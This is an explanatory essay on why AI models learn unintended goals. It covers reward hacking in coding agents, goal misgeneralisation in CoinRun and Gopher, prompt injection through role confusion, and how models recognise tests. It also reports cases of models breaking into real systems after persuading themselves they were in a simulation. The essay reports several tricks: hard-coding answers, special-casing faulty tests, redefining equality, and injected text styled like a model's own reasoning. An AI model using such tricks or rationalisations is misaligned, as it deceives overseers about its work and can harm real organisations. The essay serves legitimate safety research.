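Training can teach a model an unintended task in two ways. In specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, the score rewards behaviour the developer did not want, and the model learns that behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the score rewards what the developer wanted, but a different goal earns the same score throughout training, and the model learns to pursue that goal instead.

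A developer can distinguish gaming of the training score from a misgeneralised goal by applying that score to the bad behaviour. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), behaviour that games the score still scores highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly when pursuing that goal no longer achieves the intended one.

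### A score that a useless program can satisfy

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs that sort lists of numbers, and scores each program by the share of three fixed tests it passes. The model can try to write a real sorting program, in which case 80% of its attempts work and the rest have a bug that makes them fail every test. Or it can write a program that stores the three expected answers and returns them.

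| Program | Average training score | New lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real sorting program | 80% | 80% |
| Stored answers | 100% | Almost none |

Training on this score favours a program that stores the answers over one that performs the task. If the developer instead tests every program on new random lists, the stored answers score almost nothing and the program that performs the task scores higher.

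Testing on new lists doesn't stop every trick. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), a model learned to return an object that is treated as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between flawed scores, which developers have to revise, and loopholes in the environment, which they have to close. Using only three fixed tests is a flaw in the score, while letting submitted code redefine equality is a loophole, but the boundary is often unclear.

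### The coin that never moved

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, by Langosco and colleagues, used networks that were small by current standards and learned only from the pixels of a video game. In the game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10 of them), so the score rewarded the intended task. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that learned to go right would score as well as one that learned to get the coin.

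When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, though it sometimes picked up the coin on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the standard agent's successes were probably accidental.

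Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. A few examples in which the two goals conflict can be enough for a model to learn the right one, much as a few images of birds on the wrong background help an image classifier.

The agent could also have learned to run to the wall at the end of the level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Although the training score was correct, the part that chooses actions had learned to move right, and the part that estimates reward had learned to value reaching the wall.

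This counts as a misreading, because the coin was in view and its position should have decided where the agent went. Another experiment is harder to judge. An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. That is an error only if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than colour, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

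More recent work tries to predict such outcomes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

Language models can learn a wrong goal from examples in a prompt, without further training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's model Gopher had to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten example conversations, each with exactly two unknowns.

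Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied, so it could evidently do the addition. The examples fitted the goal of asking for whatever is unknown and the goal of asking at least one question before answering equally well. The prompt also included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known, so Gopher had the information to choose correctly between them.

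It isn't always clear which of the two problems occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have contained too few harmful questions to teach it when to refuse. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the score may have rewarded such advice.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

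Most of the evidence on specification gaming now comes from coding agents. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tests that contradict the written task. For example, the task may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a special rule for 7. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from large software projects, but on 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems.

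The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On short problems with openly contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest wordings. The strictest wording, which told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, lowered the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. One loose wording asked for code that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a model had to guess which mattered more. The other loose wording asked only for code that followed the description, but the models cheated about as often.

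Newer models still have this problem. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that every leading agent passes nearly all the tests it can see but does worse on hidden tests that combine the same features. The gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it may come from ordinary bugs that appear only when features interact.

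*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks in which cheating was possible but not necessary. In one task, an agent had to predict a value for each row of a table, and rows from the same source, such as a device, appeared in both the training data and the visible test. The agent could look up each source's average instead of learning the real pattern, but this failed on hidden data from new sources. Across three tasks and seven agents, judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of runs.

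In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for the best score, so an agent could reasonably think the lookup was allowed. If this misunderstanding were the main cause of the cheating, an explicit warning against such shortcuts should have stopped most of it, but the warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. It lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38%, so misunderstanding may explain more of the cheating in some models than in others.

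### Misreading the task or disregarding it?

A model that takes passing the tests to be the whole task has misread it, but a model that recognises what the user wants and cheats anyway can produce identical code.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 was supposed to write a fast program but planned to find and return the answer the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 said "no" 10 out of 10 times. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still cheated in most runs. METR contrasts o3 with an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and lacked the general knowledge to work out what its designers wanted.

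o3's answers show that it could recognise the cheat when asked, but not that this recognition played any part when it made the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating did match the user's intention, so the same model may misread one task and disregard another.

Beigi and colleagues tracked the change while training a 14-billion-parameter coding model on a test score with three known loopholes. At different stages, they had the model assess the same set of cheating programs. At step 40, its reasoning treated the programs as correct in 82% of cases and identified them as wrong in 11%. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. The model began cheating frequently at about step 164.

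In this experiment, the model seems to have misunderstood the task at first and later knowingly disregarded it, though some of its early errors may have been about whether the code worked rather than what the task was. The model's knowledge also affected its behaviour. When Beigi and colleagues removed the model's internal patterns that represented correctness, the tests and their loopholes, cheating fell by 26 percentage points. Ordinary failures also rose, so the removal did not simply make the model honest.

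*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found models that restated a game's rules, dismissed legitimate moves and then broke the rules, which is good evidence that they knowingly disregarded them. Repeated use of the same hack, which the paper also counts as a sign of intent, is more ambiguous, because a model that had misunderstood a rule would repeat its mistake too.

Prasad and colleagues report that six of their seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs in which they cheated. However, they also counted an agent as aware if it presented the shortcut as a success. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 77.9% of its cheating runs and questioned the method in only 1.1%. An agent that openly reports a shortcut as good work may believe that it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7% of its cheating runs and submitted the result anyway, which is much harder to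 explain as a misreading.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Other agents' work can also change what a model does with a task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test. The instructions told every agent not to write special rules for the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

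Agents may have taken the mark as permission to cheat. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. When there was no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But the teammate's code also showed agents how to pass a test that no correct program could pass, which would help explain why most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

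The agents may have misread the task, taking acceptance to mean that the rule no longer applied even though it was still in their instructions, or they may have known that it applied and disregarded it because they preferred to pass. Their written reasoning often cited the acceptance, which fits both explanations. A mistaken belief that the test was correct cannot explain most of Luna's cheating, since adding a note that the test was faulty lowered the rate only from 95% to 81%. The same note lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 86% to 44%.

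Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the instructions were clear enough for at least one model to follow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% figure does not show how often cheating would spread through teams at work.

### Why the diagnosis changes the remedy

A model that misreads its task needs more information, so developers can state the intention more clearly, give the model a way to report a faulty task, or add training examples that distinguish the intended goal from other possible goals. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

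If a model cheats even though it knows what the user wants, explaining the task more clearly won't help, so developers have to change what it can gain by cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that drop in performance, though agents could still write special rules for the tests. Penalising every detected cheat is riskier because, METR warns, it can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses.

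Clearer instructions can also help distinguish a model that misread the task from one that disregarded it. If a model keeps cheating after a clear explanation, it has probably disregarded the task. If it stops, the cause is less clear, because it may have misread the task before, or it may have understood all along and responded to a firmer order.

Correcting the score can nearly stop the cheating without removing what the model has learned. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to a correct score, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed score, and the model was cheating frequently again within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time.

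### Describing the training task differently

If developers can't fix a score, they can change the instructions to match it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programs that worked only for the visible test. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less on ordinary requests than a model trained on the same programs without that instruction. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts cannot by itself explain the result. A likely reason is that a cheat is a correct response to a prompt that asks for one, so it teaches the model less about how to treat other requests.

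The description can also affect behaviour beyond coding. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. A training prompt that called the cheating acceptable largely prevented the sabotage and harmful reasoning, but not the cheating itself. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open model, using tests such as one that checked whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence. They note that another replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

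Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the same idea beforehand, by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's statements about cheating therefore don't reliably predict what it will learn from cheating.

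The training prompts can also hide harmful behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models trained with these prompts behaved well on standard questions, but the harmful behaviour returned when a new prompt resembled the training prompt, sometimes even when the new prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present in models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning.

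## Can a model mistake who is speaking or whether a situation is real?

An agent that summarises a web page receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the text of the page and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens. If the page contains a sentence that sounds like a request, the agent has to work out that the sentence comes from the page, not the user.

To help with this, the developer's software inserts role markers, special tokens that show where each part begins and whose it is. Developers also train models to give the parts different authority, an approach that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024:

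| Role | Whose text it is | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's | Follow it, even over the user's wishes |
| User | The user's | Follow it within the developer's limits |
| Tool | A web page's, a file's or a search engine's | Use it as information, never as a command |
| Reasoning | The model's own | Trust it and act on its conclusions |

A model has to learn to rely on these markers because it receives them as tokens, like the rest of its input. If it obeys a sentence in a web page, it treats data as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection when someone planted the sentence on purpose.

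### Judging the speaker by style

In ordinary conversations, a text's marker matches its style. Text with the user's marker sounds like a person asking for something, and text with the reasoning marker sounds like analysis. A model could identify the speaker from either the marker or the style, so training doesn't determine which one it learns to use.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models identify who is speaking from the role markers or from the text itself. They put identical passages of web text inside each role's markers and trained a linear probe to identify the role from a model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. In a conversation about gardening with its original markers, the probe assigned an 85% probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning.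 The probability was 83% without any markers, and 85% when the markers assigned the whole conversation to the user.

The researchers also took text by real users and marked it as tool output. In four open models, the probe still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's. If the markers alone had determined this estimate, it would have been close to zero. This result doesn't rule out that a marker leaves some other trace in the model, which later processing could use.

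The models' behaviour also depended on style. Ye and colleagues gave six OpenAI models harmful requests along with text that imitated a model's own reasoning. The imitation raised compliance from at most 4% to between 17% and more than 80%. When another model reworded the imitation to remove the style but keep the argument, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't judging the argument.

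A model could also recognise that a command comes from a web page and obey it anyway, which would be a mistake about whom to obey rather than a misreading. To examine this, the researchers hid the same command in web pages 1,000 times with different surrounding text. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when its internal numbers least resembled those for a user's text, and 70% of the time when they resembled them most. A misreading would produce this correlation, but the correlation does not prove that misreading was the cause.

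Newer models resist such attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI uses an automated attacker in both training and this test, so part of the gain may come from the model having trained against similar attacks. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

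Other current models are far more vulnerable. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, such attacks succeeded from 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

### How well models recognise a test

Developers test agents in invented companies with made-up emails, usually without telling the model. The model therefore has to infer whether a situation is real, as well as who is speaking. If it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

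In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Each transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. They then calculated the probability that a model scored a random test transcript above a random real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

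Some of this success may come from cues that have little to do with testing. Only 24% of the test transcripts showed agents at work, compared with 44% of the real ones, and many tests were short exam questions. A judge could therefore raise its score just by telling exam questions from long coding sessions. Style also mattered, as all the judges rated real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real sessions by other models.

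A model may not have one consistent view of whether something is a test. When asked about the motivation behind tasks from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that someone wanted practical work done. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered "a test" more than 89% of the time.

These questions measure what a model can recognise when prompted, which is probably more than it notices by itself. To measure unprompted recognition, evaluators look for remarks in a model's reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting, according to OpenAI. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. GPT-6.2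 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", according to its November 2026 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that tests and real requests produced clearly different internal numbers in six models, yet more than 93.9% of the models' samples contained no sign of awareness. The two kinds of prompt came from different collections, so the internal difference could partly reflect topic or style.

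### Why "test" is usually the wrong answer

Just over half of the transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* were tests, but tests are rare in everyday use. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and 80% of real situations, which is roughly what a score of 0.89 implies if the model's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If 100 out of 100,000 situations are tests, the model correctly labels 80 of them as tests, but it also labels about 19,980 real situations as tests. Only 0.4% of the situations it labels as tests actually are tests.

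The same calculation, which is the base-rate problem of the weapon detector again, gives these results for other shares:

| Share of situations that are tests | "Test" is right, for a model with 80% accuracy | "Test" is right, for a model with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
| 1% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |

Models seem to voice the suspicion that they are being tested much less often in ordinary work than an error rate of 20% would suggest. OpenAI found it in 0.76% of past coding tasks that several models had carried out for its employees. But if one task in 1,000 were a test, even a model that recognised every test and wrongly suspected only 0.76% of real tasks would be right about just 12% of the tasks it suspected.

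The chance that a situation is a test depends on how often similar situations are tests. An email archive containing perfect material for blackmail is rare in a real office and common in safety tests, so suspicion is more reasonable there. A mistake in such a situation could also do the most damage.

### Which mistake does more harm?

A model that mistakes a test for a real situation behaves as it would in actual use, which is what the testers want to see. It may refuse a harmless exercise, but little else goes wrong. If it mistakes a real situation for a test, it may delete files or attack a computer, believing that its actions will have no real effect.

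Let r be the probability that the situation is real, H the harm an action would do if it is, and G the benefit of the action if it is a test. Going ahead makes sense only if:

(1 − r) × G > r × H

Suppose the harm an action would do if the situation is real is 1,000 times the benefit it would bring if the situation is a test. A model that is 95% sure it is in a test should hold back, because the expected harm (0.05 × 1,000 = 50) is far greater than the expected benefit (0.95 × 1 = 0.95). It would have to be more than 99.9% sure to go ahead.

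A model's suspicion that a situation isn't real does little damage as long as the model responds with caution. Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* quotes Anthropic making this point about Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a real case looks outlandish, it is safer for the model to voice its doubts than to go along with something harmful.

### True news that looked invented

A model can mistake a real situation for a false one when it is wrong about the date. If it expects the present to look like the end of its training data, true news of later events will seem invented.

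In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it rejected this and accused him of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that he repeatedly tried and failed to prove the date. Once the model could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

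*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar problem during editing. The writer gave Gemini 3 nonfiction about recent events in AI. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

Both accounts are anecdotes, so they show that the error can happen, but not how often, or whether stating the date in the developer's instructions would have worked better than having a user state it. A model is right not to accept everything a user tells it, but it should never treat a date as implausible just because it is later than the training data, since nobody can use a model before its training data ends.

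### A simulation that was real

This kind of mistake contributed to real harm in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But an outside company had mistakenly set up the test environments with a connection to the internet.

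The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). The review covered every run that might have had internet access, so this figure does not measure how often models err when they face real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

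The testers had given the models false information, so the models' first belief was not a misreading. A model misread its situation when it explained away evidence that contradicted that information. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a software package containing hidden malicious code on a public site. It reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of websites and partly because the date was in 2026. A security company's scanner installed the package, and the code stole the company's credentials.

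The date was not evidence for either view, because a model's input in 2026 will show that year both in an accurate simulation and in the real world.

### Did the belief cause the action?

A model that writes that it is in a simulation and then attacks may not have attacked for that reason. OpenAI uses another model to look for reasoning about tests that seems to lead to an action, but acknowledges that this judgement cannot establish that the reasoning caused the action.

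Anthropic tested the link between the model's talk of a simulation and its attack by editing the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model estimated a somewhat higher probability of real harm but still attacked, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Its talk of a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse than a reason, although the edits may not have fully convinced it that the systems were real.

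The UK's AI Security Institute found similar evidence when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation with what looked like accidental internet access. In results that OpenAI published, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. The simulation was presumably about as easy to recognise in both versions, so suspecting a simulation cannot by itself explain the attacks.

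Changing a suspected belief inside a model gives better evidence of whether that belief affects the model's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of test conversations. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Recognising tests had therefore improved its behaviour in them. Even with these patterns suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement over them.

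## How is misreading found before a system is used?

Average accuracy measures how often a model is right, regardless of how it reaches its answers. A model that relies on a spurious cue can therefore score well, because the cue usually accompanies the right answer in the test examples as well as the training examples.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in a benchmark where the task is to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong, given a log of its run. The benchmark's makers created the failures by inserting one error into each run. In 310 of the 311 logs from one agent, the written reasoning happened to stop right after the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, whatever that reasoning says, is therefore right for 99.7% of these logs.

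Small models trained on these logs scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without that training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added task-related reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. The trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points and GPT-4.1 lost 4, which showed that the models with the best original scores were misreading the logs. The extra text may have been distracting in itself, but a classifier with no information about where the reasoning stopped lost only 9 points.

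### Changing the input

Contrast sets are paired tests for detecting outputs that stay the same when the deciding fact changes. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew a dataset well make small edits to its test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. One example pairs a photo with a true sentence saying that two similarly coloured dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

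| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is true of two photos | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Working out which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

These models are now outdated, but the method is still in use. Gardner and colleagues also tested people on four tasks. People scored at most 3 points lower on the edited examples in three tasks and 7 points lower in the fourth, so the edited examples' greater difficulty explains little of the models' losses.

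The scores in the last column are lower than the others partly because the standard is stricter, since a model must get every version in a set right. In the photo task, a set has about two edited versions besides the original. If a model's mistakes were unrelated to each other, it would get about 0.764 × 0.611² = 29% of the sets right, almost the same as the actual 30.1%. So a correct answer to one version hardly indicated that the model would get the next one right.

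Contrast sets can prove that a model fails, but passing one doesn't prove that the model reads its input properly, because nobody can write every relevant edit. Contrast sets can also introduce new cues. In the sarcasm test by Mukhametsharip and colleagues, the strongest model's accuracy was 74.2% when each caption counted separately and 19.0% when it had to judge all three captions for a picture correctly. But the sarcastic captions came from social media and a model had written the literal ones, and a classifier trained on the captions without the pictures was 99.6% accurate.

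To check for the opposite symptom, testers make edits that should leave the answer unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020, not the satellite study of the same name) describes CheckList, which includes many such edits. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not turn a complaint into praise. Such replacements changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of cases. Other CheckList edits should push the output in a known direction. When testers added insults such as "You are lame", the same model rated 34.6% of the tweets noticeably more positive.

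Testers don't need to know the correct answers to use these two kinds of edit, because they only compare two outputs from the same model. But a model that gives every input the same output would pass every test in which the output should stay the same, so testers also need edits that should change the answer.

### Removing the part that should matter

A partial-input test removes part of the input that a model should need and checks whether the answer is still predictable. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or might be true. A simple classifier trained on the second sentence alone was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

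The cues came from the people paid to write the second sentences. One of them, asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. Words such as "no" and "nobody" became strong signs of a contradiction.

The result proves that the data contain a cue, but a model that receives both sentences might not use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested three such models on the examples their classifier got right from the second sentence alone and on the ones it got wrong. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the ones it got wrong. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cue, although the examples the classifier got wrong may also be harder.

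A dataset can pass this test and still contain a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, put one code word in each sentence of a pair. Each word appeared equally often with every answer, but the two together revealed the answer. They also gave a classifier the second sentence and the last noun of the first, such as "camera", from the unaltered dataset. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the second sentence alone to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the classifier had previously got wrong.

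A model that answers correctly without the full input may have inferred the missing part rather than taken a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question with the question removed, leaving the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or it could work out that the question was probably about recycling. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that reasoning models often infer the missing question. This is a different fault from picking the odd one out, but it still makes their scores overstate how well they read the question.

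### Splitting the errors

A model can do very badly on a small group without much effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays, 50 of them from a portable scanner:

| X-rays | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 950 | 930 | 97.9% |
| Portable scanner | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

Even if the model got every portable X-ray wrong, its overall accuracy would be 93%. Comparing the two rows reveals the problem but not its cause, since patients too ill to reach the fixed scanner may also be harder to diagnose. Small groups also give imprecise results. With 20 correct answers out of 50, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 28% and 54%.

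An average can also hide opposite results that cancel out. On another benchmark of agent failures, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that sees only the words of one step at a time. Each located 82 of 163 failures, or 50.3%. The classifier located 65.7% of the errors that the benchmark's makers had inserted, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% of the failures that agents had produced by themselves, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. A developer who saw only the tie might choose the cheaper classifier, which would miss four in five natural failures.

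Splitting results this way requires a record of which group each example belongs to. Automatic methods can search for groups without that record. They cluster test examples that produce similar numbers inside the model, then list the clusters with the most errors. A person still has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common.

Searching many groups produces false alarms. If a model is 95% accurate everywhere and a developer checks 1,000 separate groups of 20 examples, about 16 groups will show accuracy of 80% or lower by chance. The developer should therefore collect new examples from a suspicious group before trying to fix anything.

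### Heat maps and the horse pictures

Other methods look for the cue inside the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the connections that contributed to it. Every pixel ends up with a share R, and the shares add up to the score:

Σ R = f(x)

The shares form a heat map when they are displayed as colours on the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made such maps for an older type of image classifier that was good at recognising horses (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). For some pictures, the map highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Many researchers used the dataset, which contained 9,963 images, but nobody had noticed this.

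A heat map can suggest what a classifier relies on but can't confirm it alone, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A deep neural network trained on the same dataset focused on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

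The deep network had a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heat maps by eye but found when they clustered the maps automatically. One cluster of aeroplane pictures had highlights along the edges, where software had added padding to make the images square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

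Heat maps show where a cue is but not what it is. A tag in a corner is easy to spot, but if a map highlights a face, the cue could be the person's smile, age or make-up. Researchers also disagree about how well explanations reveal unsuspected cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some may be effective, in reply to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

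Researchers can also score single neurons, the units that make up a network. *Deephys* (2023) compares a neuron's average response to each category in familiar and new images:

score = 1 − |ρ|

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets of averages. A neuron that responds to water might react most to ducks in the training images and most to boats in the new ones, which would give it a high score. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a newer measure, which estimates how much a neuron depends on spurious features. The study found that networks separate these features from others only partly, and that the degree of separation depends on the network's design. A spurious feature can therefore be spread over many neurons that also encode useful features.

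### Why finding a concept does not show that the model uses it

Even if a linear probe can detect from a network's internal numbers whether a skin photo shows the edge of a microscope lens, the network's output may not depend on the lens. The network's early layers represent much of what is in the picture, and later layers can discard that information.

The probe may also succeed because of a correlation in the pictures used for the audit. If the lens appears mostly in pictures of melanoma, a network that has properly learned to recognise melanoma will contain information that predicts the lens, even if it has never represented a lens.

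Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, showed this with a network trained on pictures without lenses. They audited it on sets of pictures in which the lens and melanoma were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose, the linear probe assigned up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, even though the network could not have learned to use it.

Their method, ICON, asks how much of the variation in a layer's numbers each concept explains once the other concepts and the correct answer are taken into account. When two of them explain the same variation, the stronger one gets the credit. The shares add up as follows:

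shares of all concepts + share of the correct answer + unexplained share = 1

In the last two layers of the clean network, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance assigned to all the concepts and answers. Across networks trained on pictures in which the lens was increasingly associated with melanoma, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

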